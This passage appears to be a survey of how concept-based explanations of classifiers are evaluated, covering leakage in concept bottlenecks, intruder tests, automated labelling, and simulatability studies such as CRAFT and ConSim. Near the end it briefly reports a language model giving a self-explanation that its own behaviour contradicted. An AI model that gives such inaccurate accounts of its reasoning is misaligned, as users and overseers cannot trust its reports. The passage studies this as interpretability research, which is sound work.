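Parisini and colleagues conclude that a bad response to correction proves leakage, but that a good response doesn't rule it out. Their main example is the concept embedding model, which represents each concept with two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent". Correcting a concept selects the vector that matches the truth. Developers usually train these models with some concepts already corrected, and the model can learn to store more information about the class in the matching vector. A correction then improves the answer partly by supplying that extra information. The researchers found this in two of five datasets,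 one of them CUB.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that some leakage is necessary. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and a model that has no concept for scales will be bad at recognising reptiles unless the information gets through some other way. What matters on this view is keeping the extra information separate from the part of the representation that a correction changes. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective:

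average over examples of error( f(g(x) with all concepts corrected), y )

One test used only 22 of the bird concepts and gave the model 500 extra units with no assigned meaning. With the new term, the model identified 73.3% of species, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck. It predicted the concepts about as well as the bottleneck did, and still improved when they were corrected. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five largest weights for a species, while two copies of the ordinary bottleneck trained from different random starts shared 4.5.

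This refutes the claim that leakage always makes a model impossible to correct, but it is less convincing as a defence of the explanation. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a model without leakage has predictions that its concepts can't fully explain. That is true of why the bird belongs to its species, but the concepts can still fully explain why such a model gave its answer, even when the answer is wrong. The 26 extra points of accuracy come largely from units without names, and 500 small weights can together affect the output more than five large ones.

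### Whether the concept is in the picture

Training a bottleneck requires concept labels for the training data. A post-hoc bottleneck requires less labeling. The developer takes a finished network, learns a direction for each concept as in TCAV, and trains a new linear layer to predict the class from how far an image's activations extend along each direction. The concepts' contributions again add up to the output, but this is the output of the new layer, not of the original network.

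Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence: Metrics and Benchmarks*, checked such a model on CUB with three metrics.

- **Global importance** compares a concept's weights for the 200 species with people's labels for those species. A score of 1 means the same pattern and −1 the opposite. Many concepts scored near or below zero, and "black eye" scored −0.63.
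- **Existence** asks whether the concepts that contributed most to a prediction are present in the image. The top concept was present 49% of the time, or 55% when the model had identified the species correctly.
- **Location** asks whether the centre of the relevant body part lies within the region where the concept is most active. For the top concept, it did so 13% of the time when the region covered a twelfth of the image, and 59% when it covered half.

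The location results are barely better than chance, since a region placed at random would contain the right point about 8% and 50% of the time. The existence results are harder to interpret because Aysel and colleagues rank concepts by weight times amount, so a concept with a negative weight and a negative amount can rank highly. For an American redstart, the top concept was "white throat", although the bird's throat is black. The model may reasonably have been using the lack of a white throat as evidence. When they ranked concepts by amount alone, the top one was present 84% of the time, so the headline figure understates the quality of the directions. Location stayed poor under that ranking, at 15%. Aysel and colleagues describe their metrics as sanity checks that don't measure how useful an explanation is, and expect a bottleneck trained on labels for each image to do better.

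Saralajew and colleagues found that where concept scores peak in an image depends on whether the labels describe a species or a single photograph. With species labels, the scores for head concepts in their model with 33-pixel patches peaked near the head 80% of the time, but those for body concepts peaked near the body only 18% of the time. The model often predicted the colour of the belly from the head, which works when every bird of a species has the same labels. With labels for each photograph, the figures were 59% and 46%. In a concept embedding model, blurring the relevant body part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases but lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the scores would not explain why the prediction had changed.

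### Contributions that add up exactly

A different approach is to let the model choose its own concepts and make their route to the output traceable. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, place a sparse autoencoder inside an image classifier and compute the output only from the activations it rebuilds. The layers of the classifier are of a special type called B-cos. In its simplest form, a unit with weights w of length one computes

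output = (w · x) × |cos(w, x)|

where the cosine measures how well the input lines up with the weights. There is no added constant, so for any given input the output is exactly a weighted sum of the input's entries. This remains true through a stack of such layers. In the paper's example, a "yellow" concept supplies 4.3% of the score for "school bus". The same property lets users trace each concept back to the pixels that activated it.

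Contributions that sum exactly to the output only approximate the effect of removing a concept. Suppose a unit has weights (0.8, 0.6) and its input has values of 3 for "stripes" and 4 for "hooves". The dot product is 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8 and the cosine is 0.96, so the output is their product, 4.61, with 2.30 from each concept. Removing the stripes lowers the output by 3.17, while removing the hooves lowers it by 2.69, because either removal also changes the cosine. The contributions are still a good guide in practice. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts from most to least important, the class score fell faster with rankings by contribution than with rankings by Sobol indices or gradients.

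Nobody specifies these concepts in advance, so there are no labels to check them against. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues instead use DINOv2, another image model, to compare the parts of different images that activate a concept. Their C²-score is the average similarity of those parts minus the similarity expected from a random concept. FaCT's concepts scored 0.37, compared with 0.09 for single units of a B-cos network, and accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than 3%. The score depends on DINOv2's measure of similarity, which may differ from human judgments.

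The researchers also asked 38 volunteers to rate how interpretable the concepts were on a five-point scale, and FaCT's scored far higher than single units. Heat maps showing the relevant pixels raised ratings by about half a point for concepts from early layers. But this comparison covers concepts that had scored 2.5 or less without heat maps, and concepts chosen for their low ratings would probably score somewhat higher with a second group of volunteers even without heat maps. The ratings also show only that people saw a meaning in a concept, not that it was the right one. A separate tool names the concepts, and it labelled one "flexible" where the researchers saw limbs.

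### Building a model that is easy to test

*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* warns against taking built-in explanations at face value, because usually only part of the model is constrained. Its example is networks that answer a question by assembling a small program from modules with names like "find-max-num". The program is readable, but each module is an ordinary neural network that may not do what its name describes. The same is true of g in a concept bottleneck.

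One alternative it proposes is to design models so that the faithfulness of explanations is easy to measure. A developer can randomly hide parts of the input during training, so that the model is familiar with incomplete inputs. A deletion test, which hides the parts an explanation identifies as important, then gives some evidence about the model's normal behaviour. This training doesn't ensure that explanations are correct, but it makes the deletion test a fair way to check them.

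Training a bottleneck on corrected concepts has a similar benefit, since a correction no longer puts the model in an unfamiliar state. But this training can also teach a model to respond well to corrections for the wrong reason, as the concept embedding models show.

Either kind of training makes the route from the concepts to the output easier to check, and a strict bottleneck or FaCT already guarantees that route. Neither kind of training can establish that a score called "has stripes" responds to stripes. That is a claim about g, and testing it requires photographs that show stripes without some of the things that usually appear with them, such as a zebra on concrete or a striped sofa on dry grass.

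## Whether people can recognise the concepts

A concept score that tracks stripes perfectly is still uninformative to people who can't work out that it tracks stripes. This problem is worst for discovered concepts, which come without names. Readability, the first half of human groundedness, is how easily a person can see what the examples that activate a concept have in common. The second half is using an explanation to predict what the model will do, which is hard if one doesn't recognise the concepts.

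### Ratings, names and intruders

The simplest test is to show people the examples and ask how clear the concept is. Li and colleagues had three people rate concepts from the language model Pythia-70M on a scale from 1 to 5. The raters largely agreed, but they seldom gave a 1 or a 5, so their scores did not sharply separate good concepts from bad ones. Asking people to rate a proposed name for the concept is an even weaker test. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* points out that a language model can write a fluent label for a group of texts with nothing in common, and that a person can call the label reasonable without checking whether they would have thought of it themselves.

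A stricter test is to ask people to name a concept without first showing them a name for it. The concept is readable if five people independently write "stripes", but not if they write "stripes", "fence" and "shadow", however confident each of them feels. But someone then has to decide which names mean the same thing, and some patterns are easy to see but hard to put into words.

The intruder test doesn't require participants to rate or name concepts. Researchers devised it in 2009 for topic models, which find groups of words that tend to appear in the same documents. Participants see the most probable words in one group plus an extra word, the intruder, and have to pick it out. The intruder has a low probability in that group but a high probability in another, so it doesn't stand out just by being rare (*Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, 2021).

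Two concepts that Li and colleagues found with a sparse autoencoder show why the test works. One is active on "north", "west", "southern" and "eastern", and people would easily spot "harbour" as the intruder among them. Another is active on "task", "carbohydrates", "radiation" and "musician", where "harbour" fits as well as anything else. People can reliably find the intruder only if they see what the other words share, and the right answer doesn't depend on how generously they judge. According to *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation* (2017), the original study of the test found little correlation between how well a topic model predicted new text, which is one of the usual statistics, and how well people understood its topics.

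Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the test to sparse autoencoders. They showed people four short passages that activated a direction and one "intruder" that didn't. The activating words were highlighted in the four passages, and random words were highlighted in the intruder. Over 56 directions from a small language model, people found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy was 78% for the passages with the strongest activations, so a test that uses only top examples makes concepts look more readable than they are. Paulo and Belrose were themselves the participants, and other people might do worse.

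### Replacing the person

Testing people is expensive, so researchers have tried to automate the intruder test. One attempt, by Park and colleagues, went badly wrong. They rotated a set of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model, so that each word would have only a few large values. To check whether each resulting dimension stood for something recognisable, they gave it an intruder test with its top five words. They used a formula based on the distances between the embeddings instead of asking people to find the intruder.

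Suppose that "carpet", "Tuesday", "vinegar", "loyal" and "seven" all have a value of 0.9 on some dimension and "harbour" has 0.1. The six words are unrelated, so a person asked to find the odd one out has to guess. The formula will tend to pick "harbour", because the researchers chose the other five for being close together on that dimension. The formula measures how the researchers selected the words, so it would give a good score even to a dimension that means nothing to anyone.

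An automated judge can avoid this circularity by using a measure of similarity from another source. Li and colleagues take the words that activate a concept most, embed them with a separate model, and average the similarity of each pair. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.70 with people's ratings. Paulo and Belrose applied a similar measure to whole passages, but its correlation with human accuracy on the intruder test was only 0.48, perhaps because the embeddings reflected the whole passage more than the highlighted words. A language model's accuracy on the same test correlated much more strongly with human accuracy, at 0.84. The model also scored lower than people on most directions, which suggests that it wasn't finding patterns too obscure for them.

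Even a good judge can find the intruder without recognising the concept. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an intruder test on features from Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures. A language model found the intruder in 34.3% of 5,640 trials. A simple rule that compared only which amino acids were highlighted found it in 36.3%, and 16 of the 17 features that passed with the language model also passed with the rule. People could also succeed this way. If every photograph that activates a direction shows a zebra on grassland, people can pick out a photograph of a car as the intruder without knowing whether the direction responds to stripes, hooves or grass.

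### Familiar words and long lists

Supervised methods such as TCAV use concepts that come with familiar names, like "dog" and "bathtub". *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports three problems that these names don't solve.

First, the explanation depends on the photographs used to produce it. Ramaswamy and colleagues used two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal, to explain one network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The most important concepts for "hockey arena" included "grandstand", "goal" and "ice rink" with ADE20k, but were "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. A method that labels single neurons called one neuron "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. It gave very different labels to 60 of 123 neurons according to the paper's main text, or 69 according to its appendix. TCAV's two directions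 for the same concept, one from each collection, had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, though both usually detected the concept well in their own collection.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from what the collections contain. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal photographs and 0.5% of those in ADE20k, and Pascal's bedroom photographs tend to be close-ups of a person or animal on a bed. The researchers recommend using photographs similar to those the network was trained on. Participants in a readability test could not have detected the problem, because "horse" and "pool table" are equally easy to understand.

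The second problem is that many concepts are harder for a network to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. One measure scores how well a classifier ranks the right images first, adjusted as though every concept and class were equally rare. The median score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scene classes. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the five concepts used to explain it ranged from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door". A network that can barely recognise screen doors probably doesn't use them to recognise bathrooms.

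This is a good reason for suspicion, but the comparison is biased against the concepts. The scene scores come from a network whose layers were all trained to recognise scenes, whereas each concept got only a linear classifier on top of a network trained for something else. A network might also use a concept that it detects poorly.

The third problem is the number of concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants who got concept explanations saw a photograph and a list of concepts, and ticked the ones that were present. The interface used their ticks to compute a score for each of four scenes, and the participants guessed which scene the network had chosen. A fourth group saw example photographs for each scene instead. Most participants completed the task for ten photographs, but those with 32 concepts did only five because ten took too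 long.

| Explanation | Participants | Concepts present that people found | Median time per photograph | Network's choice identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | 25 | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

For the concept explanations, the last column shows how often the participant's ticks gave the highest score to the scene the network chose. The researchers used only photographs for which perfect ticks would always have picked out that scene, so every error came from people misjudging which concepts were present. Even with eight everyday words, participants missed more than a quarter of the concepts in the photographs.

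Participants saw that longer lists of concepts matched the network more often, then chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts. Of these participants, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that 32 is an upper limit. The methods they examined used from 112 to 1,197 concepts. The advice to keep lists short seems sound, but the limit of 32 is based more on what people preferred than on what they could do. Nobody did the recognition task with more than 32 concepts, and the results in the table don't change abruptly at 32. The longer lists also contained different concepts, so part of the decline may come from harder words.

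### Language models that name and score

A dictionary of 65,000 directions is too large for people to inspect, so researchers often use language models for both naming and scoring. The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Run the network on a large collection of text and pick out the passages that activate the direction most.
2. Ask a language model to describe in a phrase what the activating words have in common.
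3. Give the phrase to a language model, with new passages, and have it predict how active the direction will be on each word.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations. The score is usually their correlation.

With a for the real activations and p for the predicted ones, the correlation is

score = average of (a − mean of a)(p − mean of p) / (standard deviation of a × standard deviation of p)

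For example, the compass direction that Li and colleagues found is also active on the word "dorsal", which means on the back of an animal. The next table uses invented numbers to compare two possible names for this direction on one short sentence.

| Word | Real activation | Predicted from "compass points" | Predicted from "words for position" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| trout | 0 | 0 | 0 |
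| have | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dorsal | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| fins | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | 0.81 | 0.96 |

The broader name scores higher here only because the sentence contains "dorsal". On text about the weather, the two names would probably lead to the same predictions and the same score.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) used this approach to compare 100 random features of a sparse autoencoder with 100 random neurons of Claude 3 Sonnet, and the features scored significantly higher. Some evidence suggests that people would give similar scores. For *C²R* (2026), three people repeated the procedure for 30 features. Their predictions matched the language model's 97.3% of the time, and their scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the model's. The correlation is more informative, since two judges can agree on almost every word if most words don't activate the feature.

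A low score may mean that the concept is unreadable or that the language model described it badly. Paulo and Belrose therefore skip the naming step. In their comparison, human accuracy on the intruder test correlated at 0.69 with one simplified score based on names and at 0.50 with another.

### Concepts cut to human shapes

One way to get readable concepts for images is to start from pieces that people already recognise. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, by Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, does this with a method called HU-MCD. The method cuts photographs into pieces with the Segment Anything Model, which outlines objects and their parts, and runs each piece through the network in a way that ignores the missing surroundings. It then groups pieces with similar activations, and each group becomes a concept.

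In a test of the result, 41 people recruited online saw a photograph with one region highlighted and five concepts from the same class, each shown through its ten most typical pieces. They had to choose the concept that the region belonged to. They also marked which concepts they recognised and named those in one or two words. They judged concepts from ACE and MCD in the same way.

| | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
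|---|---|---|---|
| Regions matched to the right concept | 70% | 43% | 31% |
| Concepts marked as recognisable | 67% | 46% | 50% |
| Recognisable and given a distinct name | 61% | 38% | 38% |
| Similarity of names for the same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of names for different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

MCD has more recognisable concepts than ACE but a worse matching score. Grobrügge and colleagues explain that MCD's concepts for a given class look much alike, so people recognise each one but can't tell them apart. An ordinary intruder test can miss this fault because it measures only whether the examples of one concept belong together. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) makes the same point about topic models and proposes a separate human task to test whether topics are distinct.

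HU-MCD is clearly the most readable of the three, but this may be largely due to the Segment Anything Model. That model was trained partly on outlines drawn by people, so it cuts out parts such as wheels and legs regardless of what the explained network responds to. The network's activations determine only how the pieces are grouped. The resulting concepts can still reveal features of the photographs that matter for the network, such as the human hands HU-MCD found among the concepts for "tailed frog". But if a network relied on a texture running across both the frog and the hand, that would be hard to describe with such pieces.

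### Training concepts to satisfy a judge

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, went a step further and made readability part of the training. Their text classifier, ECO-Concept, learns 20 concepts without labels and computes its output from how much attention each concept pays to the words. After a first round of training, GPT-4o describes each concept from its ten strongest examples. A smaller model then reads the description and highlights the words in other examples that fit it. Further training minimises

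importance of the concept × (attention − highlighting)²

averaged over words and concepts, along with the usual errors. If GPT-4o finds no common meaning, the highlighting is set to zero, which pushes the concept towards silence. The cycle repeats until the descriptions stop changing.

When a classifier is trained to raise a score, a high score mainly shows that the training worked. The classifier may have learned concepts that people find clear, or concepts that suit GPT-4o's biases. Finding out which requires a different judge, so Sun and colleagues gave people an intruder test with four examples per question. People found the intruder in 70% to 90% of cases across seven datasets, compared with 25% for guessing. On every dataset, they did better with these concepts than with those from any of three rival methods, although on two datasets the lead over the runner-up was one answer out of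 60.

So the concepts are readable to people as well as to the judge, but it is unclear whether training on the judge made them so. The people compared ECO-Concept with other methods, not with the same classifier before the extra training. Sun and colleagues made that comparison using only automated measures, one of which again relies on a language model. They also asked people whether they agreed with the descriptions. The average ratings were above 4 out of 5, but these participants had already read the description when they judged it.

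The judge also sees only the examples with the most attention, while the classifier's output depends on attention added up over every word. Many weak responses that nobody has inspected could therefore outweigh a few clear ones. Sun and colleagues make this less likely by limiting how many concepts can attend to each word, but an intruder test on weakly activating examples would be a better safeguard. Training for readability is still less risky here than in an explanation added afterwards, because ECO-Concept changes the classifier and its concepts together, whereas making the description of a finished network more pleasant to read changes only the description.

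### Easy to recognise, hard to name

A person can recognise a concept immediately and still give it the wrong name. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that is active on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Name | Activating pictures that the name fits | Pictures fitting the name that activate the neuron | Overlap |
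|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Overlap is the number of pictures that both fit the name and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either. In what Oikarinen and colleagues call perhaps the most common kind of evaluation, people see only the activating pictures and judge whether a name fits. They then have no reason to prefer "pet" to "animal".

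The compass direction in Pythia-70M is harder, because nobody knows the right name for it. "Compass points" may be too narrow, since the direction is also active on "dorsal". The name may also be too broad, since Li and colleagues found that the direction makes the model more likely to output "ward", "bound" and "ampton", the endings of "northward", "southbound" and "Southampton". Perhaps the model uses it to complete words that begin with a compass point, and hardly at all for geography. Li and colleagues say they don't know whether the model treats these words as the same thing, as people do. A concept with readable inputs may not have readable outputs either, since their automated measures of the two were almost uncorrelated.

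An intruder test with "harbour" can't distinguish between these names, because "harbour" is an intruder under all of them. Words that fit some of the names but not others are more useful. If the direction is active on "ventral" and "upper", it covers position in general. If it is active on "home" and "out", which also combine with "ward" and "bound", it has more to do with word endings than with the compass.

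## Faithful or not, whether concepts help people predict the model

A person may recognise every concept in an explanation and still be unable to predict what the model will do. Simulatability is how well someone given an explanation can predict the model's outputs on new inputs. Madsen and colleagues treat it as another name for human groundedness. Pinto and Paquette argue that people need an accurate explanation to predict accurately, which suggests that a simulatability score measures functional groundedness as well as human groundedness.

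But a false explanation can also help people predict a model. People who believe the zebra classifier relies on stripes, when it actually relies on grass, will still predict its output correctly on most photographs.

People can also predict well while ignoring the explanation. If a classifier that separates wolves from huskies is right 95% of the time, anyone who can tell the two apart will correctly predict its answer 95% of the time by naming the animal. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) points out that it is hard to make sure people use the explanation and not their knowledge of the world. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) tested explanations of a bird classifier on people and, for this reason, reports separately how often they picked the true species and how often they picked the species the model chose.

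### Learning to predict a classifier

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, designed a test in which knowing the right answer is little help. Each participant goes through three rounds of training and testing:

1. The participant sees five photographs with the model's answers. Some groups also see an explanation of each answer.
2. The participant predicts the model's answers for seven new photographs, without explanations.

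The researchers hide the explanations during testing because an explanation can reveal the answer. In the extreme case, a heat map might encode the model's output, so people could read it off without learning anything about how the model works. Each person sees only one kind of explanation, so nobody benefits from having seen another.

The score, called utility, is a ratio:

utility = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

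If people predict 72% of the model's answers after seeing explanations and 60% without them, the utility is 0.72/0.60 = 1.2. A score below 1 means people predict the model better without explanations. The published scores use accuracy averaged over the three rounds.

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk for three tasks, each with a different classifier. The first classifier separates huskies from wolves by their backgrounds. The second sorts leaves from two plant families that laypeople can't tell apart. The third often confuses kit foxes with red foxes. For the huskies and the foxes, half the predictions participants saw were wrong, so someone who always named the right animal would score 50%.

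The original study tested only heat maps. Fel and colleagues later gave the same test to people who saw concepts from ACE or from their own method, CRAFT. They had also evaluated CRAFT by deleting concepts. The table gives utility for these methods and some of the heat maps.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map unrelated to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
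| Saliency heat map | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad heat map | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM heat map | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| ACE concepts | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and heat maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

The heat map unrelated to the model was a control, in case people pay more attention when they have something extra to look at. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, warns that a test with unfaithful explanations may measure only a placebo effect. The control scores here are all close to 1, so there is little sign of one.

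On the huskies, people who saw CRAFT's full explanations correctly predicted 94% of the classifier's answers, compared with 62% for people who saw none. But much of CRAFT's lead over heat maps comes from combining concepts with heat maps. Concepts alone scored 1.38, barely more than Grad-CAM's 1.34, and on the leaves they did no better than the best heat maps.

Fel and colleagues reused the earlier results for heat maps and for people without explanations, so the groups were recruited at different times. Differences between the groups could explain some of the smaller gaps, but they are unlikely to explain the rise from 62% to 94%.

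CRAFT helped people but did poorly on SURF, which requires an explanation to work as a formula for the class scores. A person can do well on the husky task by noticing that the background matters, without calculating class scores.

### Why the foxes are hard

None of the heat maps helped people predict the fox classifier. Colin and colleagues used a deletion test to check whether unfaithful heat maps were to blame, and found no sign of this. On the other two tasks, the heat maps that scored best for faithfulness were among the least useful. This may be because the deletion test measures faithfulness poorly, given the problems with removing parts of an image, rather than because faithfulness is unhelpful.

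Their preferred explanation was that heat maps show which parts of an image the model uses, but not what it detects there. Knowing that a classifier uses a fox's ears doesn't help much if the two species have similar ears. The highlighted parts did look more alike for the two fox species than for the classes in the other tasks.

Concepts did not help people predict the classifier's answers on the foxes, even though they are meant to supply the missing "what". Fel and colleagues report that no method beat the baseline, and accuracy with both concept methods was below it. People predicted 60% of the answers without explanations, 52% with CRAFT and 47% with ACE, while guessing would give 50%. The concepts may have taught people to recognise the two species correctly, which doesn't help them predict a classifier that is wrong half the time. The accuracies are consistent with this account but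 don't establish it.

Unreadable concepts seem a less likely reason for the failure. In a separate test, 37 laypeople saw five image crops and had to pick the one that didn't belong to a CRAFT concept but came from the same class. They were right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The test wasn't specific to the fox classifier, but it suggests that people can recognise CRAFT's concepts and still fail to predict the model.

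### ConSim and its simulated users

According to Colin and colleagues, it costs about $50 to test one explanation method on one task with people. Poché and colleagues compared methods in 24,560 settings for about $7 by using a language model, GPT-4o-mini, in place of people. Their framework, ConSim, tests concept explanations of text classifiers, such as one that reads a short biography and predicts the person's occupation. It has three phases:

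1. **Initial phase.** The simulator reads a description of the task. It may also see which concepts matter most for each class.
2. **Learning phase.** It sees example texts with the classifier's predictions, and in some settings the concepts that mattered for each one.
3. **Evaluation phase.** It predicts the classifier's output for new texts. It gets no explanations of these texts, because they could leak the labels.

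The simulator's score is the share of new texts for which it gives the same answer as the classifier. A setting is one combination of dataset, classifier, random seed, explanation method and prompt, among other choices.

Some tasks are easier than others, so scores from different settings aren't comparable. The researchers instead compared each pair of methods within each setting, giving two points for a win, one for a tie and none for a loss. A method beats a rival if it gets at least half of the available points, and its rank depends on how many rivals it beats. This ignores the size of each win, so a method that wins 60% of settings by one point of accuracy ranks above a rival that wins the other 40% by ten. Poché and colleagues also tested the average differences in accuracy, and most were statistically significant.

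The ranks were as follows, with 1 the best.

| Source of the concepts | All settings | Occupations | IMDB film reviews | Rotten Tomatoes reviews | Emotions in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Independent component analysis | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Single neurons | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| No explanation | 5 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
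| Principal component analysis | 6 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Singular value decomposition | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

Matrix factorisation ranked first on every dataset, but it requires non-negative activations, so the researchers could test it only on classifiers they had trained to produce them. Two of the methods did worse overall than giving no explanation, and on the IMDB reviews every method except matrix factorisation did.

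The benefit of explanations over no explanation also depended on whether the simulator could see the class names. With real names, explanations made no detectable difference. Poché and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o-mini was ignoring the concepts and solving the task itself, so they also ran settings that replaced names like "surgeon" with labels like "Class_0". Explanations clearly helped in those settings.

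The paper does not compare its simulators with people. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave rankings similar to GPT-4o-mini's, but this shows only agreement among language models. The paper acknowledges that there is "no actual proof" that people would produce the same ranking.

### Simulators that already know the answer

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with newer simulators and partly different datasets. The ranking stayed broadly the same, with sparse autoencoders, independent component analysis and a variant of matrix factorisation scoring higher than no explanation, and principal components and singular value decomposition near the bottom. But the paper also found that a high score may depend little on the explanation.

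They first gave the simulator only a description of the task and the class names, with no examples of the classifier's behaviour, but it still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. To reach 0.7, it has to repeat at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Testing people or simulators on a model's errors therefore doesn't completely solve the problem of prior knowledge, because an ambiguous text can mislead the simulator and the classifier in the same way.

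When the simulator could see the class names, the quality of the concepts hardly mattered. In a task with dentists, physicians and surgeons, a sparse autoencoder described "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". Singular value decomposition gave "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against "dentist". The simulator's average score was 0.712 with either method. Telling it explicitly to imitate the classifier generally lowered its scores. Explanations helped most on a dataset with easily confused classes, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulator could rely less on its own judgement.

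Hiding the class names creates a different problem, because an explanation can then score well just by revealing them. Poché and colleagues invented an empty explanation that uses the classes themselves as concepts, for example by telling the simulator that the concept for Class_0 is "surgeon". The simulator can then recognise a surgeon's biography and answer "Class_0" without learning anything about how the classifier recognises surgeons. This explanation beat every real method when the names were hidden.

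So the explanations' clear advantage in ConSim's anonymous settings may partly reflect how well each method's words revealed the class names. This is hard to separate from good explanation, since "teeth" identifies the dentist class and may also be what the classifier uses. The empty explanation is still a useful baseline, because a method that can't beat it hasn't shown that its concepts reveal anything about the model. Poché and colleagues also recommend using more of the classifier's mistakes and choosing tasks that the simulator can't easily solve alone. They tested only simulators with up to 15 billion parameters and no reasoning, so their results may not hold for the strongest current models.

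*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tries to control for prior knowledge by measuring how much an explanation improves a simulator's predictions. Its measure, Normalized Simulatability Gain, is the improvement divided by the room for improvement:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 0.60 to 0.72, the NSG is 0.12/0.40 = 0.30, meaning that they eliminate 30% of the errors. Utility is less sensitive to improvements on a high baseline. If accuracy rises from 0.90 to 0.96, the utility is only 1.07, but the NSG is 0.60.

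This study tested language models' explanations of their own answers rather than lists of concepts. Five simulators read a model's answer to one question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, then predicted its answer for another patient who differed from the first in at most two features. Explanations from 18 models improved these predictions by 11% to 36.5%. Explanations written by other models that had given the same answer helped less, which suggests that the gain doesn't come only from general information about the task.

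The test also revealed some false explanations. GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve a car away from four men into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. With the sexes swapped, it swerved. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five simulators to a wrong prediction, which is good evidence that those explanations were misleading. A positive gain is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because an explanation that mentions stripes can still help predict the output of a model that relies on grass.

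### Whether simulators resemble people

In 2021, before ConSim existed, Madsen and colleagues argued against simulated users. Making explanations informative to people is difficult and draws on the social sciences, they said, so replacing people with a simulation gives over-optimistic results. Poché and colleagues reply that their simulators do not replace human studies, but approximate them on a much larger scale and can show where one would be worthwhile. This defence is reasonable if simulators rank methods as people would, since exaggerating every method's benefit equally wouldn't matter much.

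As evidence for this, ConSim cites *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024), in which seven language models repeated a study where people had judged explanations of an app's predictions, such as whether a driver was over the alcohol limit. Some explanations gave causes and others described what would have changed the result. The language models reproduced most of the original conclusions, but which ones varied with the model and the set-up. This is encouraging, but the study compared two kinds of explanation, neither based on concepts found inside a network, so it is weak evidence on whether simulators can rank six concept methods.

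In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared people with simulators more directly. Twenty-eight volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one, with and without GPT-4's explanation.

| Who predicts | Effect of explanations on accuracy |
|---|---|
| People | from 61.4% to 63.4% |
| Stronger language model | average gain of about 15 points |
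| Weaker language model | average gain of about 31 points |

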